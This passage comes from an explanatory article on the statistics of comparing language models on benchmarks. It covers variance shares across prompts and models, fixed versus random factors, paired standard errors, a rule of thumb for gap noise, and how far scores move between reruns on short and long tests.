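| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | about 11% (the remainder) |
| Repeats of one model with one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The paper calls the last row "within-LLM variance", but that row covers only repeats of an identical prompt, so it is the seed variance. The full within-model variance for originality is the sum of the last three rows, 59%.

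The prompt's 36.4% reflects more than wording noise, because five of the ten prompts used strategies meant to change the output. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Four others made minor changes to the baseline, such as a paraphrase or added spelling errors, and Haase and colleagues found that these scored about the same as it did. A study of harmless rewordings alone would probably have found a much smaller prompt share on this task.

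The third row covers how a prompt helps some models more than others. Grok 4.1 came first for originality under the creative-person prompt and fell as low as eleventh under others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. This row matters more than the prompt row when comparing two models. If both models use the same prompt, an equal boost to their scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, but a boost to only one changes it. Averaging 100 repeated answers reduces the seed part of originality from 10.6% to about 0.1% of the original variance, but leaves this row's part at 12.1%.

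The between-model variance also depended on the prompt. For the same twelve models, it was 0.037 under the baseline and 0.112 under the creative-person prompt, about three times as large.

In the fluency results, prompts explained only 4.2% of the variance, but the differences between them were very unlikely to be due to chance. Their $F$ was 166, and chance alone would produce an $F$ above 2.5 less than 1% of the time. Each prompt's average came from about 1,200 responses, so even small differences between prompts were easy to detect.

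The figures come from one task about one object, so they don't include variance between questions. Each model ran with its provider's default settings, so the model row also includes differences in temperature and other settings. Haase and colleagues expect different shares for code or mathematics.

### Are the models a sample or a list?

Haase and colleagues give a very narrow 95% interval for the model share of variance in originality, from 40.3% to 41.6%. They computed it by resampling the responses within each combination of model and prompt, keeping the same twelve models and ten prompts. The interval shows how precisely they measured the share for those models and prompts, but it doesn't show what the share would be for another twelve models.

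Statisticians call a factor fixed when the conclusions apply only to the items studied, and random when those items represent a larger population. If the twelve models were a random sample from a normally distributed population, the population's variance could plausibly be from half to nearly three times the estimate. With the other variance components unchanged, models would account for between roughly a quarter and two thirds of the total variance.

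Treating the prompts as fixed or as a sample also changes the F test. Haase and colleagues treated them as fixed. They compared differences between models with the noise between repeats and got an $F$ of 3,607 for originality. If the ten prompts were a sample of possible prompts, the noise would also have to include how much each model's advantage changes from prompt to prompt. The standard test then divides by this model-by-prompt variation instead, and their figures give an $F$ of about 30. That is still far beyond chance, so the twelve models do differ, but the smaller figure is the relevant one for claims about how the models would compare on untested prompts.

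*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through this decision for models that grade students' writing. In its simulated data, three models grade 120 short texts under four versions of the instructions. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance in the averaged grades that reflects real differences between the texts, is 0.93 if the three models represent all capable graders and 0.98 if they are the only graders that matter. The grades are the same in both cases, but the models' disagreements about particular texts count as error in the first case and as part of the true grade in the second.

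Three models are also far too few to estimate how much models in general differ. In the same example, the estimated variance in how strictly the models grade is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends reporting such intervals, or treating the models as fixed and limiting conclusions to those models.

Models on a public leaderboard don't resemble a random sample. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that anyone can download. Many were further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and gives the largest families too much weight. Differences between submitters explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than differences in architecture did.

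A comparison between A and B treats the models as fixed, because the reader wants to know about those two, whether or not they are typical of some population. The between-model variance only describes the spread of scores across the list they appear on. Adding a model with an average of 20 and the same run noise to the five models above raises the share from 44% to 96%, but the gap between the models at 62 and 64 is still 2 points, with a standard error of 2.

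Anand (2026) found this dependence in real data in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, which studied benchmarks where one model judges the answers of others. The study covered 42 systems, each a model with one of three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance in the judges' scores. Among ten leading models, the figure was 2.8%. In a second experiment, judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. When the system's answer came first, differences between systems made up 33.7% of the variance, and leaving out the models from 2023 reduced this to 19.8%.

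Only part of the 4.5% reflects differences between models. On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the system variance came from using different prompt configurations with the same model, so reading "system" as "model" would overstate how well the benchmark separates models.

Anand prefers to report the smallest observed difference between two systems that would count as significant, because that threshold depends only on the noise. The threshold was uncertain by about 7% in either direction, but the system variance was uncertain by more than 100%, because even 42 systems provide little information about how widely systems in general are spread.

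### Comparing the spread with the noise

Some researchers report a ratio of spread to noise instead of a share. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, use one to choose benchmarks for model development. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and use the best dataset for a large model, which works only if large models trained on those datasets would rank in the same order. The signal is the difference between the highest and lowest model scores, divided by the mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few versions saved during its training, also divided by its mean. This noise therefore reflects changes in the model during training, not the effect of a new seed or prompt on a finished model.

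Across their benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted well whether small models would rank in the same order as larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79. Signal or noise alone predicted little. They also used the ratio to improve benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, they replaced accuracy with a measure based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The ratio rose from 11.8 to 14.9, and the proportion of pairs of small models in the same order as their larger counterparts rose from 74% to 95%.

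Even when the ratio is high, neighbouring models can be too close to tell apart. The imaginary leaderboard with twenty models one point apart has a range of 19 points and run noise of 2, so its ratio of range to noise is about 9.5. Heineman and colleagues report a ratio of 9.8 for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They measure a different kind of noise, but in both cases the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores and doesn't show how closely the other models are packed.

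Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, invert the ratio. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as trust and national pride. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over ten seeds to the standard deviation over 30 versions of the prompt, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' mean answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases they could calculate. They argue that in those cases a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

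Adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise when the two sources are independent, so the limit of 1 is stricter than it looks. At that limit, between 50% and 67% of the variance lies between models, depending on how the noise divides between seed and prompt. The limit applies to a single answer, and averaging over many seeds and prompts would reduce the noise. However, the seed figures for some models are too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a seed spread of zero on every question because its provider offers no way to set the seed.

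One of their questions, on whether homosexuality is justifiable, shows why a good ratio isn't enough to compare two models. Its median ratio was 0.57, well below the limit. Four of the models always gave the highest possible answer, so they had almost no noise, but also no gap between them to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its usual answer under 25 of 29 alternative prompts, so its difference from any of those four depended heavily on the wording.

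### Ranking a whole field

The share is useful for judging whether a benchmark can put a large group of models in roughly the right order. For that purpose, the group's spread is part of the question. Averaging $K$ runs per model raises the share from $\rho$ to

$$\rho_K = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K} = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

which researchers call the reliability of the averages. In the example with five models, five runs raise it from 44% to 80%, a common target.

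Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, applied this formula to agents that had to find and use specialist scientific software. They compared 432 configurations, which differed in the underlying model, the information supplied, the time limit and two other settings, and ran each five times per task. On three of the tasks, among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations accounted for 46% of the variance, so about five runs of each configuration would reach a reliability of 80%. On a fourth task, an astronomy quiz, those differences accounted for only 7%, and reaching 80% reliability would take 54 runs. Nearly all the agents had relied on the same weak specialist model for the quiz, so scores differed little between configurations.

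A few failed runs can change the share considerably. In the astronomy quiz, 4.7% of completed runs scored little better than guessing. Including them raised the share from 7% to 29% and lowered the estimated number of runs from 54 to about 10.

A reliability of 80% is easier to interpret as a success rate. If the true scores and the noise both follow normal curves, the probability that two models picked at random come out in the right order is

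$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\rho_K}.$$

This gives 85% for a reliability of 80%, and 73% for the 44% of a single run. A developer who wants to discard the weaker half of a long list of candidates may find 85% good enough. But the figure is an average over all pairs, and most mistakes involve models with similar scores. On one task in Wiedmann and colleagues, classifying DNA sequences, five runs gave a reliability of 82%, but the 95% interval for a typical configuration's mean still extended in each direction by 13% of the distance between a trivial score and the specialist model's score. For neighbouring systems in the true top ten, Anand puts the probability of getting the order wrong with one judge at 45% to 49%.

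## How is the noise on the gap between two models calculated?

Model A scored 64 in its single run and model B scored 60, but A's expected score is 60. Suppose both models always answer 40 of the 100 questions correctly and always fail 20. On each of the other 40, A has a 50% chance of answering correctly and B has a 60% chance. B's expected score is then 64, so B is better by 4 points even though A scored higher in their single runs. With these chances, A outscores B in about 15% of single-run comparisons.

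The true gap is therefore −4 points. The calculations below use only its size, 4 points. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, and a z-score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The z-scores for A and B below are calculated from the true gap. Those from a real test would vary around these values, typically by about 1 in either direction.

### Separate questions or shared questions

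The earlier standard error of 6.9 points for the gap applies when A and B answer separate draws of questions, so that the variances of their marks (0.24 and 0.2304) add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y_A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_B)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4704}{100}} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}$$

A 4-point gap then has a z-score of 0.6. As Miller points out, a reader can apply this formula to two published scores and their standard errors, even if the developers tested on different random subsets of the questions.

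When both models answer the same 100 questions, the evaluator can subtract B's mark from A's on each question. The differences are 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error of the gap comes from their variance:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_B)}{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B).$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. For A and B it is 0.136, which lowers the variance from 0.4704 to 0.1984. The standard error falls to 4.5 points and z rises to 0.9. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 237 questions per model to get the same precision.

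If a report gives the correlation $r$ between the two models' marks, a reader can get the paired standard error without seeing the marks themselves:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B.$$

For A and B, $r$ is 0.58. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks.

### What pairing leaves behind

Covariances split in the same way as variances. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the models' expected marks on a question $X$, then

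$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B \mid X)\big].$$

The last term is zero when the models draw their answers independently, because the randomness in A's answer to a given question is then unrelated to the randomness in B's. The whole covariance of 0.136 therefore comes from questions that are easy for both models or hard for both, and pairing removes no seed noise.

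The law of total variance, applied to the difference, shows what remains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x_A - x_B)}_{\omega^2} + \sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the question variance of the gap, and the other two terms are the models' seed variances. B's expected advantage is 0 on 60 questions and 0.1 on the other 40, with a mean of 0.04, so

$$\omega^2 = 0.60 \times 0.04^2 + 0.40 \times 0.06^2 = 0.0024.$$

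The seed variances are 0.100 for A and 0.096 for B. A question's difficulty has no effect on $\omega^2$ if it affects both models equally. If B were better by exactly 0.04 on every question, $\omega^2$ would be zero, however much the questions differed in difficulty.

With $K$ answers per question from each model, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2}{K}\right)}.$$

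| Standard error of the gap | One answer per question | 20 answers per question | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.9 points (z = 0.6) | 5.3 points (z = 0.8) | 5.2 points (z = 0.8) |
| Paired | 4.5 points (z = 0.9) | 1.1 points (z = 3.6) | 0.5 points (z = 8.2) |

Pairing and repetition are both needed to make the 4-point gap clear, and together they reduce the standard error by a factor of six. Without pairing, most of the variance comes from question difficulty, which repeated answers can't reduce. Pairing with only one answer per question removes that variance, but seed noise makes up 99% of what remains.

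Seed noise also lowers the correlation between two models' marks on single answers. The expected marks of A and B have a correlation of 0.99, because the same questions are hard for both, but their marks on single answers have a correlation of only 0.58. Two identical copies of A would also have a correlation of 0.58 on single answers, and the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 4.5 points. A moderate correlation in published single-run results is therefore no evidence that two models have different strengths.

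To calculate the paired standard error from real data, an evaluator averages each model's scores on each question and subtracts one model's average from the other's. The evaluator then takes the variance of the $N$ differences, divides it by $N$, and takes the square root. The order of the answers to a question doesn't matter, because A's third answer has no special link to B's third answer. Estimating $\omega^2$ separately also requires the small-$K$ correction.

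### Counting wins gives the same answer

With one answer per question marked right or wrong, only the questions on which the models differ contribute to the gap. In a typical run, B is right and A wrong on 12 of the 40 middle questions, and A is right and B wrong on 8. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of all questions that each model wins, the variance of the difference is

$$q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2 = 0.08 + 0.12 - 0.04^2 = 0.1984,$$

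the same as before.

The sign test, called McNemar's test when the marks are 0 and 1, uses these wins. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 questions on which they differ would be like a fair coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 20 tosses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, so z is $(12-8)/\sqrt{20} = 0.9$. By exact calculation, 20 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time.

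The bootstrap estimates the paired standard error by simulation. A computer draws 100 questions at random from the test's 100, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' marks on each one. It calculates the gap between the models, then repeats the process thousands of times. The standard deviation of these gaps is the estimate. If the models answered each question several times, the computer keeps all the answers to each question it draws.

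Wang shows that the paired formula, the sign test and the bootstrap agree closely when the gap is small and there are enough questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared four versions of these tests on seven pairs of models whose scores were within 2 points of each other. The tests gave the same verdict on six pairs. The exception was a 0.46-point gap between the open models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 HellaSwag questions. The usual approximation of McNemar's test gave a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054. The choice of test can therefore change the verdict when the p-value is very close to the 0.05 threshold, but it makes little difference elsewhere.

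### Making the seeds cancel as well

Pairing doesn't reduce seed noise only because the two models draw their random numbers separately. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) instead gives both models the same random numbers at each step. Each model's expected score stays the same, but the two scores now tend to rise and fall together, and this shared variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

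In an idealised version with A and B, one random number between 0 and 1 decides both models' answers to each question, and a model is right when the number is below its chance of being right. On a middle question, A is right when the number is below 0.5 and B when it is below 0.6. They differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time instead of 50%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap falls from 4.5 points to 2.0.

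The gains on real models are larger when the models are more similar. For two small Llama models on university-level computer science questions, shared random numbers gave an equally accurate estimate of the gap with 40% fewer answers. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. The method as tested requires control over the software that picks the tokens, and the models must share a vocabulary. It therefore suits a developer comparing two versions of a model better than a customer comparing two companies' products.

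The random numbers should still be new for each question, so that the noise on different questions stays independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this on small open models. In 12 runs with a separate seed for each answer, Ali detected no correlation between questions, although the test could have missed one among only a few questions. When all questions in a run shared one seed, their results were clearly correlated. A random number that favours the letter B on one multiple-choice question favours it on every question where the model picks its answer at the same step.

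### The noise in more than 100,000 pairs

The practical benefit of pairing and repetition depends on how much two models' strengths differ. Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of scores on individual questions from many benchmarks. Some of the data sets have only one answer per question, so they give only the total noise. The main plots leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, because those differences aren't in doubt.

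Seed noise was usually larger than question noise in the paired comparisons, at least at common sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from seeds. Variance is the square of standard error, so question noise usually made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Averaging enough answers to each question could remove the rest.

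Wang works through the consequences for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

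Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired 95% intervals of about 7 points on either side of each score. Two models would have to be about 10 points apart to differ significantly by that method, and many gaps in the report were smaller.

A second example comes from SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair 500 real software bugs. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model. One stayed ahead throughout, but every comparison used the same 500 bugs, so the consistency of its lead gives no information about question noise. An unpaired bootstrap found no meaningful difference, while a paired one gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance. Averaging the results on each bug over five consecutive saved versions raised the z-score to 3.5.

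If seed noise were the only noise, averaging five independent results would multiply z by $\sqrt{5}$, to about 3.8. The observed 3.5 is close to that, as expected when question noise is small. However, the five results came from successive versions of a model during training, so the higher z-score compares two stretches of training rather than two finished models.

Wang's results page gives the noise levels for training-curve data like this. On SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error is 1.9 points with one answer per question and would fall to 0.22 points with unlimited averaging. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 questions, the figures are 1.5 and 0.25. These figures are based on the assumption that the questions are independent, so they may be too low if models tend to fix or miss related bugs together.

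Such small question noise is typical only of closely related models. According to Wang's code page, reducing seed noise roughly halves the smallest detectable gap for unrelated models and shrinks it by a factor of at least six for related ones.

Wang suggests that models tend to fail the same questions because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from how often they fail the same questions. On questions with three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched more often. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, models with the same architecture, and more accurate models.

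### A rule of thumb for the paired noise

Most published comparisons don't include the marks on each question, so readers can't calculate a paired standard error directly. Wang's measurements support an approximation that needs only the models' accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) \approx p(1-p), \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This is the usual standard error of a single score, applied to the gap between two models that each answer every question once. If the two scores differ, $p$ can be their average.

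The formula follows from a simple model of question difficulty. Suppose both models have the same chance $u$ of answering a given question correctly, and $u$ varies across questions according to a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution. This distribution is U-shaped for $p$ near one half: many questions are almost always right or almost always wrong, and fewer lie in between. Its mean is $p$. A general Beta$(a,b)$ distribution has variance $ab/\big((a+b)^2(a+b+1)\big)$, and here $a+b=1$, so the question variance of one model is

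$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \frac{p(1-p)}{2}.$$

A model's total variance is $p(1-p)$, so the other half must be seed variance. When the evaluator subtracts one model's marks from the other's, the question variance cancels because both models have the same $u$. Their two seed variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = \frac{p(1-p)}{2} + \frac{p(1-p)}{2} = p(1-p).$$

This even split is also why two rows in the HumanEval table are equal. Averaging removes the half of the unpaired variance that comes from seeds, and pairing removes the half that comes from questions.

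Wang found that the Beta distribution fits the observed success rates on individual questions well. For A and B, whose scores average 62%, the rule gives a standard error of 4.9 points, slightly above the true 4.5.

The rule can hold even at low temperature, where seed noise becomes question noise. If each model drew one random answer to each question and then always repeated it, two models with the same original chance $u$ would still disagree on a question with probability $2u(1-u)$. The noise on a single run would therefore be unchanged. Wang found that the total noise at low temperature usually followed the rule, except when models reasoned in text before answering.

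Kotawala's data provide a separate check on the rule. For two models with similar scores, the rule amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, which would make the unpaired variance twice the paired variance. In 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks, Kotawala found a median ratio of 2.15. The ratios ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so the true standard error was between about 0.6 and 1.2 times the rule's value.

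The rule fails in a few recognisable situations:

- On a multiple-choice test where the models are mostly guessing, every question has about the same chance of a correct answer. Pairing then has nothing to remove, and the standard error is close to the unpaired value, about 1.4 times the rule's.
- Near-copies of one model can have much less noise than the rule predicts if their answers barely vary. Two results from the coding system SWE-Fixer fell outside the trend on SWE-bench Verified because the system applied a fixed filter instead of drawing new answers.
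- When no model can solve a large share $f$ of the questions, the Beta model fits only the rest, and the variance becomes $p\big(1 - p/(1-f)\big)$. For a score of 40% with a fifth of the questions out of reach, that is 0.20 instead of 0.24.

The rule also overstates the noise in scores that average several answers per question. Wang's evidence comes only from benchmarks scored on correctness, so it may not apply to other scores, such as ratings of style.

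### Testing a published gap

For scores near 50%, the smallest significant gap under this rule is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10 points on 100 questions, 3.2 points on 1,000, and 1 point on 10,000. The threshold is smaller for scores further from 50%, so the full formula is the better choice there.

The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects and counts how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports newer scores of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither page shows error bars, but the percentages convert to whole numbers of projects.

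| Comparison | Successful projects out of 240 | Gap | Standard error by the rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 38 and 20 | 7.5 points | 2.1 points | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 20 and 15 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 99 and 51 | 20.0 points | 3.0 points | 6.7 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 51 and 50 | 0.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.2 |

The leads of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 are significant even with the unpaired formula, which gives z-scores of 2.5 and 4.8. A reader who doubts that the rule applies can use that formula as a stricter test, since two models' marks are rarely negatively correlated.

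The two smaller gaps aren't significant, and an exact two-sided sign test shows this without the rule. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by five projects. The evidence for that lead would be strongest if Opus 4.8 alone succeeded on five projects and GPT-5.5 alone succeeded on none. Even then, the p-value would be 6.25%, the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way (2 cases in 32), which is above the 5% level. With one attempt per project, a lead of fewer than six projects therefore can't be significant in this test, so Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra isn't either.

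### Why a leaderboard can't give each model one error bar

Many leaderboards print a margin of error beside each score, but the margin for the gap between two models also depends on how correlated their marks are, which the printed margins don't show. For example, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one result as 50.75% ± 3.61. If a rival model had the same margin, the margin for the gap would be 5.1 points with uncorrelated marks, 3.6 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.5 with a correlation of 0.99.

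Correlations vary this much on a real leaderboard. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, and found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbours in the ranking. The seventh and eighth models were 0.91 points apart with a correlation of 0.90, and the eighth and ninth were 0.86 points apart with a correlation of 0.75. Although the gaps are almost equal, Kotawala's figures imply standard errors of about 0.20 points for the first pair and 0.32 points for the second, which give z-scores of 4.5 and 2.7.

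The eighth model is in both pairs, and its score has a standard error of about 0.45 points. A reader who combined that with a similar standard error for the seventh model would get a standard error of 0.64 points for the gap and a z-score of 1.4, and would miss a clear difference.

Choosing the bars more cleverly doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose models 1 and 2 are close relatives, as are models 3 and 4. The gap between relatives has a standard error of 0.2 points, and any other gap has one of 0.5. For bars $e_1$ to $e_4$ to combine correctly, the relatives require

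$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = 0.04 \quad\text{and}\quad e_3^2 + e_4^2 = 0.04,$$

so the four squares must add up to 0.08. But comparing model 1 with 3 and model 2 with 4 requires

$$e_1^2 + e_3^2 = 0.25 \quad\text{and}\quad e_2^2 + e_4^2 = 0.25,$$

which makes the same total 0.50. No set of four bars can satisfy both.

Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, compromises by combining each model's results against all its opponents into one rating. CRUXEval calculated error bars by comparing every model with one reference model. Wang points out that both methods lose information specific to a particular pair. When most pairs on a benchmark follow the rule of thumb, a single noise level for the whole benchmark is a reasonable guide, but it can still be wrong for closely related models.

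Miller recommends publishing the gap, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a long leaderboard would need a large table. Releasing every model's score on every question avoids this, because readers can then calculate the paired standard error for the two models they want to compare.

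## How far do scores move between reruns, and are reruns enough?

With the chances assumed for model A, rerunning the same 100 questions typically moves its score by 3.2 points. Researchers have measured this spread on real models by giving them the same test many times. Scores move much more on short tests than on long ones, even when the answers to single questions are just as unstable.

### Reruns of short tests

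AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, is a popular test for models that reason at length before they answer. Evaluators usually use 30 problems from one year, so each extra right answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models on the 2024 problems 20 times each, changing only the seed. The same model's scores differed by up to 15 points between runs, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, a set of 40 competition problems.

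The paper's text gives the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points, but 15 is impossible if the answers are independent. The standard deviation of a score on 30 questions is largest when every answer is a coin toss, which gives $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. The paper's table of results, with ten runs per model, gives standard deviations mostly between 2 and 8 points on the 2024 problems. The larger numbers in the text make more sense as the difference between a model's best and worst runs.

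Noise of this size matters because developers often publish the gain from training an existing model further. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains from several recent training methods fell within the range of scores from rerunning the base model. For example, the developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests. The three models' average scores over ten runs on the AIME 2024 problems were 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for their base model.

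A gain inside the rerun range can still be real, because the range describes single runs and an average of ten runs varies much less. DeepScaleR, trained from the same base model, averaged 37.0%. The base model's runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so about one in 25 of them would reach 37.0% by luck. But the gap between the two ten-run averages is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, for a z-score of 3.2. The best Open-RS model has a z-score of 0.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues also identify DeepScaleR as the only model in this group with robust gains across benchmarks.

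Larger models vary as well. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes running several models 50 times on the 2025 AIME problems, and reports scores from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper shows these results as smoothed curves, which probably exaggerates the extremes. The DeepSeek model's standard deviation was 5.8 points, at which 50 runs would typically span about 26 points rather than the reported 40.

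Comparing models is still risky when each score is an average of five runs. Abdin and colleagues warn that two such averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. The measured standard deviation of 5.8 points is consistent with this. It gives the difference between two five-run averages a standard error of 3.7 points, so differences of up to 7 points are ordinary.

Changing the hardware can move scores too. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and the AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of this is probably seed noise. If each cluster's score averages ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by about 4 points on average. A gap of 8 points or more would appear by chance in fewer than 5% of such tests, but a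 6-point gap wouldn't be unusual. Evaluators can avoid hardware effects by running the models they are comparing on the same hardware.

### Why long tests move less

An agent's result on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same setup on 32 test cases. The agent passed in some runs and failed in others on 16 of the cases, but the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

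Bjarnason and colleagues found the same contrast on a much larger scale in February 2026. They collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified by running each of 12 configurations ten times. One configuration, the model DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness, fixed 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. In five attempts, it would fix 52.9% at least once but 15.5% every time. Five attempts would therefore give mixed results for more than a third of the bugs, yet the score on the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of just 1.5 points.

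The score moves little because good luck on some bugs cancels bad luck on others. With one answer per question, the variance between reruns is the seed variance divided by the number of questions, $\sigma_S^2/N$. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 bugs implies a seed variance of about 0.11, which is half the total variance for a score of 34.4%. On a 30-question test, the same seed variance would give a standard deviation of about 6 points.

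Wang's rule of thumb also assumes that seed noise makes up half of a model's total variance. If it does, the standard deviation between reruns is

$$\text{SD}_{\text{rerun}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{2N}}.$$

This formula needs only the score and the number of questions, and it comes close to the published measurements:

| Model and test | Source | Questions | Mean score | Measured SD | SD from the formula |
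|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues, April 2025 | 30 | 28.7% | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, AIME 2025 | Abdin and colleagues, April 2025 | 30 | 51.5% | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| o3-mini-high, AIME 2025 | Abdin and colleagues, April 2025 | 30 | 82.5% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues, February 2026 | 500 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
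| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues, February 2026 | 500 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Omni-MATH | Abdin and colleagues, April 2025 | about 4,000 | 63.4% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A measured spread far above the value the formula gives suggests that something changed many answers at once. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, o3-mini-high scored 74.6% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points over five runs. If its answers to the 4,000 questions were independent, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.7 points at that score. A batch of failed requests in one run or a change on the company's servers could cause the larger spread.

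Current agents still show noticeable rerun noise on short benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) had 16 agents speed up 32 scientific programs and scored each by the average share of running time it saved. Most agents ran once, but GPT-6 Astra and Tencent's Hy4-Preview ran three times, and their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. In the main results they scored 47.2% and 45.2%. With this much noise, the standard error of a single-run gap is about 5 points, so the 2-point gap gives no evidence that either is better. The data also can't show that Hy4-Preview is less stable, because two equally noisy agents with three runs each would produce standard deviations at least this far apart about half the time.

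### The unexplained quarter in ReasonBENCH

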